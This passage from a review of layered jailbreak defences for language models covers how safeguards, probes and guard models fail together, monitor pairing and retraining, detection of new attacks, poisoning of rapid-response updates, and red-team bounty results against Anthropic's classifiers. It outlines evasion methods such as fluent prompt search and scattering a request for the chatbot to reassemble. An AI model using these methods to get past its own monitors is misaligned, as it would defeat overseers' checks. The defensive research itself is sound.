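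They measured all three quantities with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are old and small by current standards.

Two of the seven safeguards examine the text of the prompt. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the model assigns very low probability, and a token-anomaly check looks for unusual text without using a model. Two probes, both simple classifiers, read the model's internal state at an early layer and a middle layer. A guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, checks both the prompt and the reply. The other two safeguards change how the model responds. A refusal prompt adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse, and a perturbation check, based on SmoothLLM, takes a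 vote over four altered copies of the prompt.

### What each safeguard stopped

The main attack was a search that built fluent prompts, kept the most promising ones and recombined them. It ran three times per request against each safeguard, for 300 attempts in all. In a second attack, a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the target's replies. Two other attacks were fixed: one added the same odd string to every request, and the other sent the request unchanged. The table gives the attack success rates on Vicuna.

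| Safeguard | Fluent search | Rewriting model | Fixed string | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 7% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 32% | 7% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 3% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Perturbation check | 65% | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

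Against the fluent search, the guard model cut the success rate from 74% to 3% and the perturbation check cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference. The searches against safeguards started from prompts found in the search against the undefended model and then continued for longer, so the 75% success rate against the refusal prompt doesn't mean that this safeguard helped the attacker.

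The likelihood filter blocked every prompt containing the fixed string and none of the fluent prompts. A developer who tested it on only one of these attacks would misjudge how well it works.

The guard model's effectiveness also depended heavily on the attack. The rewriting model did worse than the fluent search against every other safeguard because it tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720. Against the guard model, it succeeded 19% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the other 81% of attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard model made little difference against this attack.

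The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the fluent search, did best against the rewriting model, cutting its success rate from 22% to 7%. Combining it with the guard model is worth considering because each was strong against an attack that the other handled badly. But an attacker would look for a prompt that beats both, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not include this pair among those they assembled and attacked.

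### Comparing the safeguards with no defence

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between attack successes on shared requests. It ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. Two safeguards that did nothing would also have a high correlation, because the model complies with some harmful requests more readily than others, so these figures are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses on their own.

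To find out how high, they compared repeated runs of the search against the undefended model. The average correlation was 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, two runs with this correlation both succeed on about 67% of requests, compared with 55% if their successes were unrelated.

Only five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620, the highest by 0.026. That difference is too small to matter, since comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The experiment therefore found no pair of safeguards that failed together more often than two attacks on the undefended model succeeded together.

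Independent failures would have a correlation near zero, but these pairs of safeguards averaged 0.585. That average doesn't show that any particular pair shares a fault, such as relying on the same misleading signal. Much of the correlation comes from differences between the requests. After Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average fell to 0.171.

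The result is less surprising given that five of the seven safeguards barely reduced attack success. Attacking a model through two such layers is much like attacking the undefended model twice, so the comparison gives little information about pairs of effective layers.

The guard model and the perturbation check were the only two that made a clear difference to the fluent search. The correlation between their misses was 0.049, which is weak evidence of independence. The guard model let through only 9 of the 300 attempts (3%), while the perturbation check let through 65%. At those rates the correlation can't exceed about 0.13, and nine misses are too few to measure overlap well.

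Measuring the safeguards on shared inputs had a similar problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, taken from all the searches. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so both let the model's own replies through and their correlation was 1.000. Four of the seven safeguards let through the model's own reply to at least 770 of the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any test of this kind.

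The middle probe's block rate on Llama-2 was misleading. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the attacks succeeded on almost exactly the same prompts with the probe as without it (a correlation of 0.965).

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the fluent search against whole stacks on Vicuna. They compared the results with an estimate from the separate attacks on each layer, which counts a request only if the search succeeded against every layer.

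| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Assembled stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly and perturbation checks | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did somewhat better than its best layer (57% compared with 65%). The seven-layer stack let through 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone let through 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

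The estimate was lower than the measured rate for every stack except the full one, which had too few successes to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but the randomness of the search alone could produce a gap of about this size. Against the undefended model, each of two runs succeeds on 74% of requests, but both succeed on only about 67%. When an estimate requires several separate searches to succeed, a chance failure in any of them makes the defence look stronger. It's still right to distrust such an estimate, but the gap is weak evidence that the layers interfere with each other.

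### The cost in false refusals

The evidence of interference is much stronger for harmless prompts, where no search is involved. Alotaibi and Ahmed count a *false refusal* when a safeguard blocks a harmless prompt or the model refuses to answer it. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With one safeguard added, false refusals ranged from 8 with either of the two text checks to 39 with the refusal prompt. The guard model produced 26.

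Of the 100 prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of these seven versions, which would suggest a 60% refusal rate for the full stack. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had answered with each safeguard on its own. This is probably because the refusal prompt and the perturbation check both change how the model responds. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and later layers then examine a changed reply.

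The separate false refusals overlapped, so the estimate was 60% instead of the 81% it would have been if they were independent. But interactions in the assembled stack more than cancelled this benefit.

Against this attack, the full stack was a much worse choice than the guard model alone. It stopped at most two more attempts in 300 and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because the harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the adjustable thresholds to block only 1% of general instructions, but the middle probe's threshold blocked 26% of these harder harmless prompts. The full stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals.

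Llama-2 was a less useful target for measuring overlap. Even without safeguards, the fluent search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the correlations between undefended runs varied too widely, from 0.171 to 0.504, to compare meaningfully with the pairs. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused all 100 harmless prompts, half of which Llama-2 had refused by itself.

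Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the weaker Vicuna as their main target because overlap can be measured only when safeguards sometimes fail. Their method therefore works best on weaker models, which developers would least want to use, and its results may not carry over to current models with stronger safeguards.

### Overlap without an attacker

The middle probe's wasted blocks on Llama-2 are an example of the problem Karne studied. The model's own refusals are in effect another layer, so a monitor adds nothing by catching a request that the model would refuse anyway. The monitor needs to catch the harmful requests that the model would answer.

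Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared three equivalent wordings of each. The target was Gemma 4, a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight tries. The seven monitors were four text classifiers, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its state on known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

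In the set of wordings that the model answered most often, every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered (4% to 55%) than of those it refused (26% to 71%). One probe caught 71% of the refused requests but only 22% of the answered ones. An ordinary benchmark would not show this difference, because it counts every harmful request equally.

Karne then tested all 21 pairs of monitors on 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. A pair flagged a request if either monitor did. The best single monitor was gpt-oss-safeguard, a text classifier from OpenAI, and the best pair combined it with WildGuard, another text classifier.

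| Monitors | False positive rate | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Same monitor, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, each monitor at 1% | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, stricter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| All seven, stricter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

The pair cuts the misses from 153 to 108, but it also flags more harmless prompts. Loosening the single monitor's threshold to the same false positive rate gives nearly the same result. When Karne held single monitors and pairs to a 1% false positive rate, the best single monitor did at least as well as every pair that flagged a prompt whenever either monitor did.

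At these stricter thresholds, 15 of the 21 pairs missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The best pair missed 163 requests, compared with the 149 expected under independence. This overlap is real but fairly small. Even with independent misses, the best pair would have beaten the single monitor by only 4 requests. The pairs did badly mainly because two monitors have to share one allowance of false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold and misses more harmful requests by itself.

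Averaging the scores of gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, instead of letting either one flag a request, reduced the misses to 133 at the same 1% false positive rate. This may be because averaging can catch a request that both monitors score moderately high, while the either-monitor rule misses it if both scores fall below their thresholds. However, this was the only one of the 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single monitor.

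Adding a guard can still reduce attack success. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) found that some pairs of guards reduced it more than either guard did alone when the attacks weren't adapted to the defences. However, they didn't compare the pairs and single guards at equal false positive rates.

### Training a monitor on what it misses

Since pairing monitors helped so little, Karne tried data augmentation on one of them, a text classifier called Qwen3Guard. The training set contained 450 of the harmful requests, and the test used the other 197. Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts after each version of the training.

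| Training data | Answered requests caught | Reworded harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average caught on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

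Adding the reworded harmful requests to the training data nearly solved the original problem, but the monitor then flagged 16% of harmless prompts reworded in the same way. That style of wording had appeared only in harmful training examples, so the monitor learned to associate it with harm. Adding reworded harmless prompts cut the false alarms to about 1%, and the monitor still caught 89% of the answered requests, up from 24% before the extra training. This supports the earlier advice to include altered harmless examples when retraining a filter.

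The remaining drawback is that the monitor flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contained an alarming word, compared with 0.4% before. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding more harmless examples with such words and penalising the monitor for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from an existing collection, but this lowered the share caught on the other benchmarks from 55% back to the original 44%.

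The 89% was measured on new requests, but they were reworded in ways familiar from the training. The other benchmarks are better evidence about unforeseen attacks because they include kinds of disguise that the training left out. The gain on them was 11 percentage points, which is useful but much smaller. The pair measurements used monitors without this extra training, so they don't show whether the retrained monitor would work better in combination with the others.

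### Mixing different kinds of layer

Most of the monitors that Karne paired were learned models doing similar jobs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared four language models with a rule layer that has no learned model. The task was to block dangerous actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a production database. The rule layer checked each action against 174 text patterns, and the language models judged the same actions.

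Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. 5.2% of the actions got past both models, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both it and one of those two models, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rule layer's misses and those of any of the four language models, but the data were too limited to establish independence.

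Making one layer more accurate doesn't always improve the combined defence. Adding a set of cloud-security patterns cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth. But among the actions that any three of the four language models all missed, the larger rule layer caught the same ones as before. The new patterns mostly caught actions that all four models already caught. A developer should test a new layer on the attacks that get past the existing layers, as well as on a general benchmark.

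There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on rules. The rule layer missed 53% of a set of actions from areas that the default rules didn't cover, so even if its misses were independent of another layer's, it would stop only about half of what that layer missed. On another team's collection, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the rule layer's misses overlapped more with those of the language models. Yang didn't test an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the 174 patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

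Probes and text classifiers might also complement each other, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports for Anthropic's safeguards. The pairs in Karne's study give mixed support. One of the probes and gpt-oss-safeguard missed the same 201 requests, almost exactly the 203 expected if their misses were independent. The same probe shared 205 misses with WildGuard, more than the 186 expected.

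Choosing language models from different developers seems to help less. Yang found no clear advantage from doing so. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes to read how 15 models judged true and false claims, rather than attacks. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. As the formula for two layers implies, adding a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors.

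Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, using what amounts to a metamorphic relation. For example, exactly one of the statements "17 is larger than 12" and "17 is smaller than 12" is true. If two models both accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, whichever one is false. If the models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true one in 6 of those 10, the check finds 6 of the 10 shared errors.

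The consistency check misses the other 4 because at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is consistent but wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that probes trained on both statements of each pair often made this error. Training a detector to be consistent can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for a consistency check to find.

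## Detecting new attacks after deployment and retraining on them

Some attacks may get past a defence however many layers it has. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should plan for this. They think it unlikely that any one model will withstand every present and future attack, because every model in *MultiRobustBench* failed almost completely against at least one. They want each defence to include a quick way to update the model when a new attack appears, a property they call *adversarial resilience*.

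### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai, Xiang and colleagues also define a simpler version, *continual adaptive robustness*, as a contest over time. At time $t$ the attacker can use a set of threat models $K_A(t)$, which grows as the attacker discovers new methods. The defender knows about a set $K_D(t)$, which grows when, for example, a research group publishes an attack or the company's own security team finds one. The defender has to keep the model's error rate within three limits:

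- On clean inputs, it never exceeds $\delta_{\text{clean}}$.
- While the attacker has a method that the defender doesn't know, and for a short period $\Delta t$ after the defender learns about one, the error rate under attack stays below $\delta_{\text{new}}$.
- At all other times, it stays below a stricter limit, $\delta_{\text{known}}$.

For a spam filter, this might mean missing at most 5% of spam normally and at most 40% when spammers use a new trick, then getting back to 5% within two days of the developer learning about the trick. A filter that missed 80% of the first picture spam would fail this test even if the developer fixed it the next morning. So even with quick updates, a system still needs some resistance to unforeseen attacks.

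The two-day deadline starts when the developer learns about the trick, which could be long after spammers start using it. The definition also assumes that the developer then knows every change the attacker can make, and so can apply those changes to correctly labelled training data. Adversarial resilience is harder to achieve, and it describes the position most operators are in. The deadline runs from the first use of the attack, and the defender sees only the attacked inputs that arrive. These inputs are unlabelled, there may be few of them, and the attacker may have planted some.

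### Noticing that attacks have changed

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, and having people label every prompt worked no better.

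Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if attacks change slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a single website, sampled by popularity, so the detector saw many templates repeatedly. If a completely new kind of attack appeared, the detector might label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a separate monitor for new attacks. It looks for prompts that drew a harmful reply, replaces the harmful request with each of ten others, and flags the prompt if the new replies contain at least five kinds of harm. This is in effect a metamorphic test, since a general-purpose jailbreak should still work when the request changes. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector with weekly retraining. However, it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed.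 The monitor can't prevent the first harmful reply, because its check starts from that reply.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look at a stream of attack prompts and ask whether any known source explains it. A *source* is one attack method used against one model. From the model's internal state, they calculate how far a prompt $x$ lies from the typical prompt of each known source $k$. They compare this distance, $S_k(x)$, with the distances of $n_k$ stored prompts from the same source to get a p-value:

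$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of stored prompts at least as far away as } x}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, the p-value is 0.05. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt didn't come from that source. Their detector, Persist-3, uses this evidence as follows:

1. For each known source, average $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that best explains the recent prompts.
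3. Raise an alarm if this number is at or above a threshold $\tau$ for three prompts in a row.

A spam filter's developer might have stored examples of two known attacks, padding and misspelling. A run of padded messages would raise no alarm because it would match the stored padded examples, even though it would look nothing like the misspelled ones. A run of picture spam would match neither set, so it would raise an alarm.

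### What the detector guarantees

Each decision depends on the last 12 prompts. Suppose they all come from known source $j$, and let $\mu$ be the average of $-\log p_j$ for prompts from that source. If $\tau > \mu$, Qian and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm at that moment is at most about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{22\,(\tau-\mu)^2}{(\log(n_j+1))^2}\right)$$

With 99 stored prompts, $\mu = 1$ and the threshold from the main experiment ($\tau = 2.556$), this limit is about 8%, which is too high to be much use for a detector that makes a new decision after every prompt. The limit also doesn't apply just after an attacker switches between two known sources, when the last 12 prompts include some from each. In practice, false alarms were rare, occurring in none of the 1,835 streams of 1,000 prompts from a single known source and in 0.6% of the streams that switched between known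 sources.

A false alarm here means mistaking a known attack for a new one, because the streams contained only attack prompts. Like new attacks, ordinary prompts might not match any known attack source, so an operator would first need another way to separate attacks from normal traffic.

The guarantee of detection requires the new source to be well separated from every known one. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the average evidence against the closest known source exceeds $\tau$. With $K$ known sources and at most $n$ stored prompts for each, the detector catches the new source with probability at least $1-\eta$ once it has a full set of prompts from that source, provided it averages over at least

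$$W \ge \frac{(\log(n+1))^2}{2\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{3K}{\eta}$$

prompts. With 99 stored prompts, ten known sources and $\Delta = 1$, a 90% guarantee needs a window of 61 prompts instead of ten. Halving $\Delta$ raises this to 242. If a new source produces the same p-values as a known one, no detector that relies on those p-values can tell them apart. Across 11 attack methods, the correlation between separation and detection rate was 0.98.

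The detector works best on attacks unlike known attacks, so it may complement adversarial training, which often protects better against attacks similar to those in training. The most dangerous new attacks would then be those that the detector classifies as familiar but that still defeat the trained model.

When streams switched halfway to a source withheld from the detector, Persist-3 detected the switch 46% of the time within the remaining 500 or so prompts. A detector that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it 65% of the time. In shorter tests, Persist-3 raised an alarm after about nine prompts on average, excluding the sources it never detected.

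Mixing new attacks with familiar ones also made detection harder. When the stream alternated between known and new sources every 12 prompts, 45% of the new runs set off an alarm. When it alternated every three prompts, only 8% did, though 61% of the streams still set off at least one alarm. Qian and colleagues did not test an attacker who watches the detector and adapts to it.

A detector that misses about half of new sources can still help an existing filter. One filter blocked 39.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%. After an alarm, the system sends every later prompt to a stricter review. The 47.1% figure depends on the assumption that this review always prevents a harmful reply.

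### Learning from one example

A developer who finds a new attack may have very few examples of it to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) use data augmentation to get more. A language model writes imitations of the observed jailbreak that make many different harmful requests, and the developer retrains an input filter on these imitations and harmless prompts.

The test covered six kinds of jailbreak, with one observed example of each and 1,000 attempts to imitate it. Retraining the filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as requests hidden in a different code. It barely increased the share of harmless prompts refused. Average success across both sets of attacks was about 1.3% when the filter trained with the imitations and 12% when it trained only on repeated copies of the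 original examples.

The altered versions are a better test of what happens after an update, because attackers will change a method that stops working. However, Peng and colleagues chose these versions in advance and didn't search for weaknesses in the retrained filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might be able to exploit them.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

An update can also undo earlier training. Dai et al. measured this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* by training a CIFAR-10 model against four attacks in turn. They started with adversarial training on small overall changes, then made short updates for spatial distortion, small changes to each pixel, and recolouring.

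They tried adding a penalty to every stage of training, including the first:

$$\lambda \max_{x' \in N(x)} \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's list of raw scores for the classes, so the penalty trains the model to keep its scores under attack close to their clean values. The penalty closely resembles variation regularisation. The supporting theorem gives a limit on the difference in loss between any two attacks, based on how far each can move the scores. Unlike the 2022 theorem on unforeseen attacks, it doesn't require one threat model to contain the other, so a developer could in principle use it to compare padding with picture spam. But the developer can't calculate the limit for an attack nobody has seen.

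The table shows how well each updating method preserved accuracy against spatial distortion, the second attack in the sequence. The union column gives the share of images that the final model classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Attacks used in each update | After learning distortion | One update later | Two updates later | Final union accuracy | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
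| Newest only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest only, with penalty | 61.5% | 47.3% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Mix of old and new | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Mix of old and new, with penalty | 65.1% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Worst known attack for each image | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Training only on the newest attack removed almost all the protection against distortion within two updates. Keeping old attacks in the mix prevented most of this loss, even without the penalty. Training on the worst known attack for each image gave slightly better union accuracy than the mix with the penalty, but its last update took two and a half times as long.

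Retraining from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% union accuracy in 61 hours, while an update reached 34.9% in 3.4 hours. A developer who needs to respond quickly might well accept the lower accuracy. On the other two image datasets, however, retraining from scratch gave better results than updating.

The penalty also helped before any update. In a model trained only on small overall changes, it raised accuracy against distortion from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%. But in a separate test against twelve attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%, so an attacker who could choose among all twelve would still succeed on about 94% of images before the first update.

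### Monthly updates to a malware detector

Malware detectors already need regular updates because malware changes quickly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports that 27% to 50% of each month's malware families in its data had not appeared the month before. Its detector, which turns programs into images, is trained each month on older malware and 500 labelled programs from that month, then tested on the next month's programs. The study covered five such pairs of months in 2024.

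One attack uses full knowledge of the malware detector to make small changes to the image representing a program, without having to produce a working program. Another uses only the detector's scores and edits the program itself while preserving what it does. Monthly updates on new malware did not protect the undefended detector against these attacks. The image attack evaded it 100% of the time and the program-editing attack 13% of the time.

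| Training | Weak image attack | Strong image attack | Program editing | Ordinary malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak image attacks, old and new programs | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Edited new malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Edited old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

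Adversarial training on weak image attacks cut their success rate to 3.2%, but attacks allowed to change the image four times as much still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on those stronger attacks lowered their success rate to 12.1% at best. Training on edited malware did not protect against image attacks, and training on image attacks did not consistently protect against edited malware. Protection transferred less well between attack types here than in the text-message experiments.

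Adding edited versions of the old malware to the training data cut the success rate of program editing from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detector then caught less than half as much ordinary malware, which would leave almost any operator worse off. The attack success rates also count only malware that every version of the detector caught before the attack. Even without adversarial training, the detector missed about 30% of ordinary, undisguised malware.

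The researchers suggest training a separate detector on each attack and flagging a program if either detector identifies it as malware. They haven't tested this, and it could raise the false positive rate. They also used the same two attacks every month, so the experiment measures how well protection lasts as malware changes, but not how quickly a defender could find a third attack and retrain on it.

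### Harm before the update

Suppose spammers send 1,000 picture messages a day and 80% get through. If the operator takes five days to notice and one day to retrain, 4,800 messages reach users before the update. In this case, better monitoring would help more than faster retraining, because halving the time to notice would stop 2,000 of those messages, while halving the retraining time would stop 400.

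Letting through a few thousand unwanted adverts is tolerable if it reveals a new trick, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful reply could do serious damage. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of replies, or tries the method on minor requests first, because the developer has a chance to intervene. They also suggest paying outsiders to report new jailbreaks, so that developers can learn about some methods before malicious users do.

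### Attackers who poison the updates

A defence that learns from live attacks lets attackers supply some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies this weakness in the rapid-response method. The attacker submits working jailbreaks with altered contents, which the system accepts because they are still harmful. The system then turns each into about three training examples, so 18 poisoned prompts make up 1% of the training data.

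This sort of training can go wrong even without an attacker, as it did when Karne's monitor learned to treat a style of wording as a sign of harm. A poisoner could try to cause such an error. Adding harmless examples that share the unusual features of the new attacks might also help against poisoning.

The weekly self-labelling method could be vulnerable too. Piet and colleagues found that it didn't corrupt their detector, but they assumed attackers who were unaware of the detector or didn't adapt to it. Dai, Xiang and colleagues' approach, continual adaptive robustness, avoids the problem by having the developer generate attacks from trusted training data. The developer can do this only after someone has figured out how the new attack works.

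Developers can also test each update on trusted harmless prompts and old attacks before releasing it. These tests should reveal broad damage and forgetting, though they could miss an error that affects only a few unusual prompts. More thorough testing also delays the update, and the original attack keeps working until the update is released.

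## Evidence from production safeguards and paid red-teaming

An operator who tests every update before release still needs someone to attack the whole system to find its weaknesses. Companies that run public chatbots use people or programs to do this, a practice called *red-teaming*. Anthropic and Google have published results for defences that combine several techniques, and both have put such defences into public products.

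### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions on a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, whose "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. For example, users may ask about high-school chemistry but not how to buy restricted chemicals.

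A language model without safety training generates questions and answers on all these topics. The developers then translate and reword them, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They train two classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text. One classifier screens prompts, and the other screens the chatbot's reply as it is written and can stop it partway through.

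This design applies data augmentation and a form of adversarial training to the classifiers, not to the chatbot. The augmentation relies on the same kind of assumption as a metamorphic relation, in this case that a forbidden request should still be forbidden after translation. Training with more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no method got it to answer all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product.

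They then ran a sample of the testers' prompts against systems with fewer defences.

| Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly provided most of the protection. However, the testers had written these prompts for a system with both classifiers. An attacker who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on beating it, so the 2% probably understates how often that classifier would fail on its own. The rate with no defences is low probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the defences.

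A later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests with jailbreaks missing from the training data, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. This is a strong result, but Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that worked best on their collection of jailbreaks, which may have improved it.

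In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because they could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could retrain them as attacks appeared.

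### Screening the prompt and reply together

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text and have the chatbot reassemble it, or get the chatbot to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. As with the diverted spam filter in the second section, neither the prompt nor the reply looks harmful by itself. The disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks lowered a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

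Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judges the reply in the context of the prompt. This joint classifier needed 50% more computation, so they built a two-stage cascade. A classifier about a third of the size screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to a larger one. The safeguards then needed 5.4 times less computation than the joint classifier, although updating the larger classifier alone gave a threefold reduction. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses the chatbot's internal activity.

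Paid outsiders tested each system by attacking it. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
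| Older system, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less to run and doesn't seem to be less robust as a result. It is much less certain that it is more robust than the two-stage version, because testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and the two-stage version's rate would have produced one or two.

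There is better evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the older one. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in the three newer systems over a combined 993,000 queries. If every system were equally robust and every query an independent attempt, a gap this large in favour of the newer systems would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. Queries aren't independent, though, because one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

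Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two systems by raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions, and giving testers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes should have helped testers find more vulnerabilities. But the researchers also stopped charging queries against a tester's credits, which might have encouraged more careless attempts and so lowered the rate of vulnerabilities found per query.

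Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to develop. One attack got all eight answers from the joint classifier, after 100 hours. No attack in the bounty programme got all eight from the two-stage version or the final system, which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours.

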